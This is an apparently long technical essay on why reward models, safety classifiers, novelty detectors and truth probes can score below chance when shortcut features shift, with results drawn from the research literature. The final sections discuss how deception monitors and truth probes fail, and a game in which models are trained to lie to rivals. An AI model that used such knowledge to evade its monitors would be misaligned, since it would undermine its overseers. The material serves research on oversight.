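- **Confounding.** Experts cite the law and also give right answers, so citations and correctness go together. If a website then gives novices a tool that inserts citations automatically, most citations come from the people who make the most mistakes.
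- **Selection.** Citations might be unrelated to correctness among all the answers people write, but moderators delete wrong answers that cite the law. Cited answers are then more often right among those that remain. A site that instead publishes any answer that is either right or cited will show a negative association.
- **A changeable process.** People who look up the law tend to get the answer right and add a citation. A language model might learn to add citations mainly when it is unsure, because they make a weak answer look better.

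*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) built a version of the coloured digits for each structure. In the first, colour and label share a common influence. In the second, colour depends on the label. In the third, colours are random, but some combinations of colour and digit are more likely to enter the dataset. In both the second and third versions, green images make up 90% of the positive images in one training set and 80% in the other, but 10% in the test set. In the third version, the relation between the label and the colour flips even though the relation between the label and the complete image never changes.

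Correcting for the shortcut requires knowing which of these structures is present. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, compare a hidden common cause with conditioning on a common effect, and show that adjusting for the shortcut helps in one case but can introduce bias in the other. They favour the common-effect account, partly because ordinary training fails on coloured digits. That is weak evidence, because all three versions in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* contain the same kind of flip, so we can't infer the cause from a failure at test.

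A link is safest when the feature causes the target through a mechanism that stays the same, or when the feature is part of what the target means. The legal rule in an answer is part of what makes the answer right, but the citation is not. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + noise

Here X₁ and the noise in Y have variance σ², and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 for any σ². A regression on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, these weights are 0.09 and 0.91.

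If X₂ becomes *a*Y + noise and the weights stay the same, the covariance of the prediction with Y is proportional to 1 + 2*a*σ². The prediction therefore becomes negatively correlated with Y once *a* falls below −1/(2σ²), which is −0.05. An effect of the target can match it so closely on the reference distribution that the cause gets little weight, and then even a slightly negative link between the effect and the target is enough to reverse the prediction.

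Arjovsky and colleagues also suggest that many machine-learning tasks are safer than this, because people label the inputs by looking at them. The input then causes the label, and the link should hold as long as annotators keep judging in the same way. This helps a reward model if its target is what raters prefer. If the target is correctness, however, the raters' preference is one more feature whose link to the target can change. Deception monitors are probably more exposed, because the words and activations they use are mostly effects of deception or of things that accompany it. Every new round of training can change how a model produces those words and activations.

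### Why positive links need not chain

Correct answers can get lower scores on average even when correctness is positively correlated with citations and citations with scores. Suppose every wrong answer has one citation, while 60% of right answers have none and 40% have four. Right answers average 1.6 citations, so correctness and citations are positively correlated. A reward model that scores answers only by their number of citations gives 0 points for none, 5 for one and 6 for four, so an extra citation never lowers the score. But right answers average 2.4 points and wrong ones 5, and the AUROC is 0.4.

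In a signed causal graph, each arrow may carry a plus or a minus. According to *Causal Diagrams*, an arrow from A to B gets a plus only if raising A shifts the whole distribution of B upwards or leaves it unchanged, whatever the values of B's other causes. Raising B's average is not enough. In the example, correctness raises the chance of four citations but lowers the chance of at least one, so the arrow from correctness to citations has no sign. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, so one unsigned arrow leaves the whole path unsigned.

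*Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2010) connects these signs to covariances. Two variables cannot have a negative covariance if every directed path from one to the other is positive and every common cause pushes both in the same direction. *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) gives counterexamples showing that such results fail under looser conditions.

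Under this rule, an oversight signal will not reverse, however much the strengths of the links change, as long as every link keeps its required sign. In the two-feature model with independent noise, one path runs from the target to the score through the content and another through the shortcut. Both paths are positive when *a* is positive. When *a* is negative, the paths have opposite signs and the outcome depends on their sizes, which is why there is a threshold at −0.25. With correlated noise, the link from content to score was negative from the start. Prompt difficulty breaks the condition on common causes if it raises scores and lowers accuracy.

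The guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. A feature has no sign if it raises the score of nearly every answer but lowers the score of a few, and when a large neural network produces the score, most features probably have no sign. The rule also doesn't cover filtered data.

### Why training favours shortcuts

When the content is only partly informative, as in the two-feature model, the best predictor of the target on the reference distribution uses the shortcut. Networks also use shortcuts when they could do without them. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied tasks in which the content predicts the label perfectly and a simple linear rule can separate the classes, and found two reasons why networks still use the shortcut.

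One reason is geometric. Consider the maximum-margin classifier, the linear classifier with the smallest weights that still puts every training example at least a distance of 1 on the correct side. Fitting more examples by their content takes larger weights, probably because a bigger set contains harder cases. It is therefore cheaper to let the shortcut handle the majority of examples, where it agrees with the label, and to use content for the minority where it doesn't. Let *r* be the size of the content weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its weight *w* satisfies

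1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

When *r* is 1, the upper bound is zero and the classifier ignores the shortcut. When *r* is below 1/16, *w* is more than 0.5, so flipping the shortcut on a majority example lowers its margin by 2*w*, which is more than 1. Every majority example that was exactly on the margin is then misclassified.

The other reason is statistical and comes from gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps. At the start, all examples affect the weights about equally. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share *p* of them, the first steps increase its weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1. The gradients then shrink as the fit improves, so removing that weight can take exponentially long. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the shortcut was uninformative, then duplicated the examples where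 it agreed with the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies left the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the larger set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the dependence on the shortcut disappears when both causes are absent. They expect harder tasks and deeper networks to fail in other ways too. So a developer can't assume that a signal ignores shortcuts just because the content would have been enough without them.

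### Does higher validation accuracy protect?

Higher validation accuracy protects against many distribution shifts but not reliably against a flipped shortcut. In the two-feature model, start with a score that uses only the content and gradually add weight on the citations:

| Data | AUROC, content only | AUROC, half the best citation weight | AUROC, best citation weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (*a* = 1) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
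| Link halved (*a* = 0.5) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Link lost (*a* = 0) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Link flipped (*a* = −1) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

If the link only weakens, the signals that do better in validation mostly also do better on new data. If it vanishes or flips, those signals do worse than the others on new data. The row with the lost link shows that this can happen even when none of the signals has reversed. Research on this question compares whole models, so an inverse correlation means that validation picks the wrong model and doesn't imply that any model is below chance.

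There is extensive evidence that validation accuracy does help. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points fell almost on a rising straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for a new collection of everyday photographs, 98.4% for satellite images from later years and 88.1% for wildlife photographs from new camera sites. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

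Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that classifiers sort by whether they contain tumour, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals were between about 50% and 95% accurate at a new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten networks on the same tissue images for between one and ten passes over the data. In nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. A method that forces classifiers to use different features gave a wider range of models. Across these models, as accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new one first rose and then fell, much as it does in the table's row with the halved link. Inverse correlations also appeared,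 to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets.

According to Teney and colleagues, earlier studies missed such patterns because of which models they compared. When Teney's team kept only the models with ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the plot showed a vertical line instead of the falling trends. Studies that discard every model with less than the best validation accuracy have the same problem, since they remove the models that could have shown a trade-off. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse correlations are.

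Noisy labels can make accuracy on familiar data negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on coloured digits until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test set had clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise, networks that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the test set, but with more noise the correlation turned negative. They then trained over 400 models on satellite images in which region was linked to the label. The correlation was negative when the labels were noisy and the models fitted all of them, but positive when the labels were clean or training left some of the noisy labels unfitted.

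No rule based on the real content can reproduce a wrong label, so a model that fits one has to put weight on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. This does little harm on familiar data, but a shift that moves many of these features in an unfavourable direction pushes examples across the decision boundary. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the probability of an error on a shifted example is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of nuisance features the model uses. More data can make this worse, because at a constant rate of label noise the model has more wrong labels to fit. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data.

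In the image experiments, a shortcut without label noise was not enough to produce an inverse correlation. This is consistent with the two-feature model, where the correlation can stay positive if the link only weakens. Preference labels for reward models are also noisy, so a developer who trains a reward model until it fits every label takes a risk that validation will not reveal.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in a shortcut. If out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy on these benchmarks, that is little evidence about whether models rely on shortcuts. According to an earlier version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (also 2025), a test can reveal this reliance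 when the shortcut's link to the target reverses or its signal-to-noise ratio drops far enough.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found benchmarks where models' validation accuracy correlates positively with their accuracy on new data overall, but negatively on some subsets. They searched each benchmark for the subset of examples on which models with better validation accuracy did worst. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images. For sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

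A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples misclassified most often, which suggests the search was not just collecting hard or mislabelled cases. The subsets show only what could happen if the new inputs came mainly from them.

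In one of the benchmarks, models classify online comments as toxic or not, as a safety classifier does. Among 710 language models, the correlation was −0.3 or lower on a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 comments from the shifted distribution. On a platform whose traffic resembled that subset, the classifier with the best validation accuracy would tend to be a worse one.

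## Which reward models, safety classifiers and novelty detectors have scored below chance?

Many reward models have scored below chance on pairs where the wrong answer is longer, better formatted or more confident than the right one. A few also score below chance on ordinary comparisons of safe and unsafe responses, and novelty detectors for images score far below chance on images that are simpler than their training data. Moving a reward model from one preference dataset to another usually lowers its accuracy, but not to below chance.

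### Wrong answers in a better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote almost all the answers, both right and wrong, and an uncensored model wrote the harmful responses. The benchmark has 129 chat prompts, 529 maths problems, 228 programming tasks and 441 safety prompts.

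Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three styles for the right answer and three for the wrong one make nine pairings per prompt, which fall into three splits:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
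| Right answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Chance is 50% in all nine cells. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on Easy and badly on Hard, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes.

In one example, a reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

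| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024 but scored below chance on Hard. Thirteen of the top 20 models did too, although all 20 scored at least 64% on Normal. These models could distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones when the styles matched, but style affected their scores more than correctness did when the two conflicted.

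The three splits give a rough measure of how much style affects Skywork's scores. If the score gap between a right and a wrong answer is the sum of a content part, a style part and normal noise, Skywork's accuracies correspond to average gaps of 1.23, 0.67 and −0.09 standard deviations. Style then shifts the gap by about 0.66 standard deviations in either direction, roughly as much as correctness does, so Skywork is near the reversal threshold of the two-feature model.

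Skywork's Hard accuracy averaged 46.6%, but it was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in programming. The benchmark weights its four domains equally, so chat and safety must average about 64%. The model averaged 95.7% over all three safety splits, so its Hard score on safety must have been at least 87%, which leaves at most about 40% for chat. The model was therefore below chance in three of the four domains, and only its safety score brought the average close to 50%.

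A Hard score above 50% doesn't prove good judgment either. SOLAR scored higher on Hard than on Easy, so it must lean towards short, plain answers. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that existing multi-objective reward models, which score qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, tended to be weak on Easy and Normal but were not among the worst on Hard.

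There is limited evidence that these results matter for training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained on them. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced language models that depended less on style. Across maths, programming and safety tasks, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained model's performance (p = 0.07).

The leading reward models have since improved greatly on this test. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report an average of 96.0% for their best model. That average weights the three splits equally, so the model's Hard score must be at least 88%. Other reward models still score below chance on Hard. *SteerRM* (2026) tested a correction for formatting bias, which raised one Gemma-based model's Hard accuracy from 39.1% to only 44.8%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated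 Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing correction methods raised Hard accuracy but consistently lowered Easy accuracy.

### Right answers that sound unsure

Good results on length and formatting don't carry over to other features of style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a major leaderboard at the time. They compared right answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to wrong answers stated directly.

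The Skywork model's average accuracy over four question sets fell from about 73% without the hedge to 46% with it. With the hedge, it scored 26.5% on multiple-choice versions of school maths problems. The four newer reward models scored below 50% in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The fifth model, an older one based on DeBERTa, scored below 50% on all four sets, but it averaged only about 49.5% without the hedge, so it had no working signal to reverse.

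The reward models seem to use directness as a shortcut for judging correctness. Direct answers are probably right more often than hedged ones in ordinary preference data, but in this test directness is associated with error. All five reward models also scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers in most cases on nearly every question set. Training a language model with such a reward model would discourage it from admitting doubt when it is wrong.

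Fein and colleagues also tested the effect of length. They compared wrong answers to school maths problems with right answers of similar length, and then with right answers rewritten at nearly three times the length. The older model's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 83.7% when the right answer was long, as expected from a bias towards length. The four newer models' accuracy fell from between 75% and 85% to between 56% and 71%. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. The effect of length changed sign in these four models, but they still scored above chance.

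A user's suggestion can be as damaging as hedging. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer from the user. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI then favoured the user's wrong answer 58% of the time, while the best of the five models did so 24% of the time.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

In these tests, researchers chose the feature that opposes correctness. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, instead used three existing datasets of helpfulness preferences, which differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules. For each dataset and each of two model families, they trained six reward models by different methods and tested them on the other two datasets.

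Accuracy was lower than on the training dataset in 61 of the 72 transfers, but it never fell below 50%. The worst case was a small Llama model that scored 74.0% on its training dataset and 53.0% on another. In transfers between three harmlessness datasets, models from the same Llama family stayed above 61%.

Le and colleagues moved reward models only within each category, helpfulness or harmlessness, so the link between length and preference kept its sign in every transfer. Moving a reward model from helpfulness to harmlessness data would probably have been a harder test, because the link reverses. The preferred response is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in the harmlessness datasets. A rule that always chose the longer response would score 59% on Anthropic Helpful, a helpfulness dataset, and 34% on RAIL, a harmlessness dataset.

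Reward models for robots also lose accuracy without reversing overall. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with human evaluators who had watched real robots attempt tasks. These models score each frame of a video, and the total should be higher for the run that people preferred. The three models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of runs correctly when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52% to 62% when it used tools.

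The reward models do give high scores to some bad runs. In one video, two of the three models keep raising their scores while a robot pouring nuts from a cup spills some outside the plate. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consists mostly of successful runs. One of the models learns to predict what fraction of a successful video has elapsed. Later frames in those videos are always closer to success, but time also passes in a failed run, so the model's scores can rise as the run gets worse, even though it still ranks most pairs of runs correctly.

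### Safety classifiers

Hate-speech classifiers often label harmless text as hateful when it contains hateful words. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test cases, to find such errors. The cases are grouped into 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability, such as handling negation. *HateCheck* tested two BERT models fine-tuned on public datasets and two commercial systems, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The fine-tuned models and Perspective misclassified most statements that negate hate, most replies that quote hate to condemn it and most reclaimed slurs.

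An error rate above 50% on one kind of harmless text doesn't mean that a classifier has reversed, and these three flagged hateful text even more often than harmless text. Over the whole test set, the rates were:

| Classifier | Hateful cases flagged | Non-hateful cases flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first dataset | 75.5% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| BERT, second dataset | 65.5% | 51.5% | 0.57 |
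| Perspective | 89.5% | 51.8% | 0.69 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 13.4% | 0.48 |

Only SiftNinja scored below chance. It flagged a relatively small share of the harmless cases, but an even smaller share of the hateful ones. The gap of 4.4 percentage points is larger than sampling error would explain if the cases were independent, but many of them come from the same templates. A developer who looked only at errors on harmless text would have picked the wrong classifier as the one below chance.

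Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. This seriously harms the people who write them, but it doesn't show a reversal. Pooling dialects could produce one, just as pooling easy and hard prompts can.

Stronger evidence of reversal comes from reward models judging safety. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave 27 models 1,183 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. Five leading reward models scored the safe response higher in 84% to 92% of pairs, but seven of the 27 did so in less than half. Two of these seven, at 48.9% and 49.2%, are within sampling error of chance. The other five ranged from 30.3% to 41.1%.

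Four of those five are chat models whose own probabilities serve as the reward. The fifth, UltraRM-13B, is a dedicated reward model and scored 31.9%. All five did reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard general benchmark, averaging between 69.9% and 80.9%. They probably scored below chance on these pairs because they learned mostly from preferences about helpfulness, where a full answer usually beats a refusal. Nobody built these pairs to oppose a particular feature of style, so the result is closer to a natural failure than the results on the Hard split are.

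A good average can also hide a reversal on one kind of content. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had reward models compare stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones. A Skywork model scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher in 49% of pairs overall, which looks neutral, but the share was 57% for race and 36% for gender. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse, so most have the wrong sign for gender if the target is avoiding stereotypes.

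### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector flags inputs that differ from a system's training data, so that people know when to distrust the system's outputs. One natural design uses a generative model, which learns a probability density over its training data. The detector flags an image as unfamiliar if the model gives it a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found a failure of this design in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. On average, Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 images 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072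 dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

When a model is trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, using low likelihood to detect house numbers gives an AUROC below 0.1, one of the largest reversals on record for any signal. The reversal doesn't occur when the datasets are swapped, since a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods, as it should.

Even a perfect generative model can fail in this way. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values in the reference data is independently normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this exactly. New images have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.8. The average log-likelihood of the new images is higher by

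3,072 × (1 − 0.8²)/2 ≈ 553 nats

while the log-likelihood of reference images has a standard deviation of only 39 nats. Almost every new image therefore gets a higher likelihood than almost every reference image, and the AUROC is practically zero. If the standard deviation of the new images were 1.2, the detector would work almost perfectly. Nalisnick and colleagues explain their result in a similar way: the house numbers have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 but vary less. They also raised the likelihood of images by reducing their contrast.

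Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation based on image complexity in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. Models assign high likelihoods to simple images with large smooth areas, even when trained on very different data. An image's likelihood also closely tracks how small a file an ordinary compressor can reduce it to. Complexity therefore confounds the comparison, because it lowers likelihood and the unfamiliar images here happen to be less complex.

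Their correction subtracts the compressed size. If *p* is the model's likelihood and L is the size of the compressed file in bits, the novelty score is

−log₂ *p*(image) − L(image)

The corrected score subtracts an image's size under a general-purpose compressor from the number of bits the generative model needs to encode it, and a high score marks the image as unfamiliar. This raised the AUROC for house numbers from below 0.1 to above 0.9. The result depends on how well the compressor measures complexity. When the unfamiliar images are more complex than the reference data, their complexity helps to detect them, so subtracting it can remove useful information.

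Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, start from the difference between density and probability. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, so a region can have an enormous density and still contain almost no probability. Take a space with ten dimensions and a model with two regions:

| Region | Width | Volume | Density | Probability |
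|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 in all ten directions | 1 | 0.9999 | 99.99% |
| Thin | 1 in two directions, 0.01 in the other eight | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹² | 0.01% |

A point in the thin region has a density about a trillion times higher, but the model would generate one there only once in 10,000 attempts. The local dimension at a point is the number of directions in which one can move from it and stay in the region. It is ten in the broad region and roughly two in the thin one. Kamkari and colleagues argue that the house numbers lie in regions of low local dimension. Their detector estimates this dimension from the generative model and treats an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high.

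The two explanations overlap, since a simple image usually has fewer ways to vary. But a compressor can estimate an image's complexity without the generative model, while local dimension describes the model's density around the image. Local dimension also explains why a model can assign high likelihoods to images of house numbers yet never generate one. The complexity correction is easier to compute, but local dimension makes it clearer why no threshold on likelihood alone would have worked.

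### Scores below chance that are not what they seem

A poor prompt template can make a good signal look reversed. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. In one part, the reward model has to score the more pleasant of two situations higher. The first template put the question "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" in the prompt and each situation in the response. Five leading reward models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 on the standard test set, where chance is 0.5.

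The earlier prompt asked a yes-or-no question, and a description of a situation is a strange reply to one. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, the same five models scored between 0.693 and 0.787. The 70-billion-parameter model that had scored 0.417 rose to 0.693.

The pairs were also faulty in another part of ETHICS, on whether actions are acceptable. The researchers had paired neighbouring entries with opposite labels, which joined unrelated texts in 806 of 1,560 cases. On properly matched pairs, the reward models scored between 0.394 and 0.893 with the first template and between 0.959 and 0.996 with a template whose instruction fitted the task. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.394, which looked like a clear reversal, to 0.996. Scores on longer stories stayed close to chance with either template, so these stories seem hard for the reward models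 to judge.

The score of 0.394 would matter to anyone who used that template in practice, but it isn't evidence that the model rates wrong actions above right ones when the prompt makes sense. Templates can also change the sign of other results. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, but in only about 13% once the prompt asked for a continuation of the text.

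Counting ties as errors can also push a score below chance. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models account for the style of answer a prompt asks for. A small language model that graded each response separately got 43.8% of pairs right. Separate grades often tie, and the test counts ties as errors. If at least 12.5% of the pairs were ties, counting each as half right would raise the score to 50% or more.

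Zhou and Li's best reward model result for choosing among four responses was 49.3%, nearly twice the 25% expected by chance.

Leaving out part of a score can also produce a reversal. Some chat models are trained directly on preferences with a method called DPO. Each implies a reward, which is the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. Liu and colleagues computed this reward with and without the starting model. For a model trained on one preference dataset, average accuracy on their benchmark was 58.8% with the starting model and 44.6% without it. Without the starting model, the reward is just the response's log-likelihood, which depends heavily on the text's length and predictability.

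Some measurements are too unstable to interpret. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same inputs with a different batch size, which changes only how many inputs the computer processes together, 2% to 20% of the decisions about pairs of gendered sentences changed.

### How often do signals reverse?

Below-chance results are common when researchers set a feature against the target and rare when they don't:

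| Test | Does the test set a feature against the target? | Results below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Hard split, top 20 reward models | Yes, length and formatting | 13 of 20 |
| Liu and colleagues, Normal split, same models | No | 0 of 20 |
| Fein and colleagues, hedged right answers, four newer models on four question sets | Yes, hedging | 11 of 16 |
| Fein and colleagues, long right answers, same four models | Yes, length | 0 of 4 |
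| Le and colleagues, transfers between helpfulness datasets | No | 0 of 72 |
| Tian and colleagues, robots using tools | No | 0 of 3 |
| Ghazaryan and Dönmez, safe and unsafe responses | No | 7 of 27 |

These counts can't be combined into one rate. The 72 transfers share datasets and base models, so they amount to far fewer than 72 independent trials. Liu and colleagues picked their top 20 by an average that includes the Hard split, so the share below chance among all the models they tested is probably higher. Five of the seven failures on safety are too large to be explained by sampling error, and most come from chat models that nobody would now choose as a safety judge.

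The Hard split also doesn't measure how often reward models fail in use, because it contains only pairs in which style favours the wrong answer. Suppose some pairs in use are like the Hard split and the rest are like the Normal split. The 2024 Skywork model would score below 50% overall only if more than 88% of the pairs were like the Hard split. For BTRM-Qwen2-7B, which scored 34.5% on Hard, the threshold is 56%.

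## Why do probes of a model's internal state fall below chance in new contexts?

The examples used to fit a probe may not distinguish its target from something else that the network represents. If the two then disagree in a new context, the probe may follow the wrong one and score below chance. That score makes it look as if the model had hidden or lost the truth, even when a different probe can still find the truth in the same activations.

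A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations. The difference-of-means method sets the weights by subtracting the average activation vector of the false examples from that of the true ones. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict the labels. In both methods, only the labels connect the probe to truth, so any other feature of the activations that varies with the labels will also affect the weights.

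### Statements containing "not"

The best-known early failure involved negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth detector using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes did well on statements about scientific facts, a subject left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated these statements, so that "the earth orbits the sun" became "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so chance was 50%.

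| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after adding other negations to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

Two of the three probes tested on negated statements about companies also scored below chance. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy slightly above chance (last column).

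*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) identifies a shortcut feature that could cause this, the probability a model assigns to the text. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between this probability and truth was 0.85 on statements placing a city in a country. It was −0.63 on the same statements with "not" added, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to separate likely from unlikely text with no factual content. These probes could pick out true statements on datasets where truth and probability were positively correlated, but did worse than chance where the correlation was negative.

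According to Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, a model's activations contain one direction that tracks truth in general and another that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Suppose that making a statement true shifts the activations by a vector **g** whatever its wording, and by a further vector **p** that changes sign if the statement is negated. True and false affirmative statements then differ by **g** + **p** on average, and negated ones by **g** − **p**. A difference-of-means probe fitted on affirmative statements has the weights **g** + **p**. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is

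(**g** + **p**) · (**g** − **p**) = |**g**|² − |**p**|²

So the probe inverts whenever **p** is longer than **g**, regardless of the angle between them. This is the *a* = −1 case of the two-feature model, where the signal reverses if the shortcut is stronger than the content.

The relative lengths seem to change with depth and model size. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true statements about cities separated from false ones in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular and eventually aligned. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers were also opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model, but they were the same in the 70-billion-parameter one. Probes can still fail in later layers, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did in the last nine layers of their model.

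Fitting the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements should help, because the average of **g** + **p** and **g** − **p** is **g**. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. But **g** may be less general than this account assumes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and the task, appearing in earlier layers for factual statements and later ones for reasoning. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the directions and affected how well the probes generalised.

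### A game with allies and rivals

The same ambiguity can make a truth probe trained on an honest model fail on a deceptive one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a simple game. A system prompt (text placed before the conversation) gives a language model a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu used rewards to train some models to do this and instructed others to do it in the system prompt.

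In the main version, every prompt also gives a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit. The probe takes the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. Each trial has two labels that a probe might track:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

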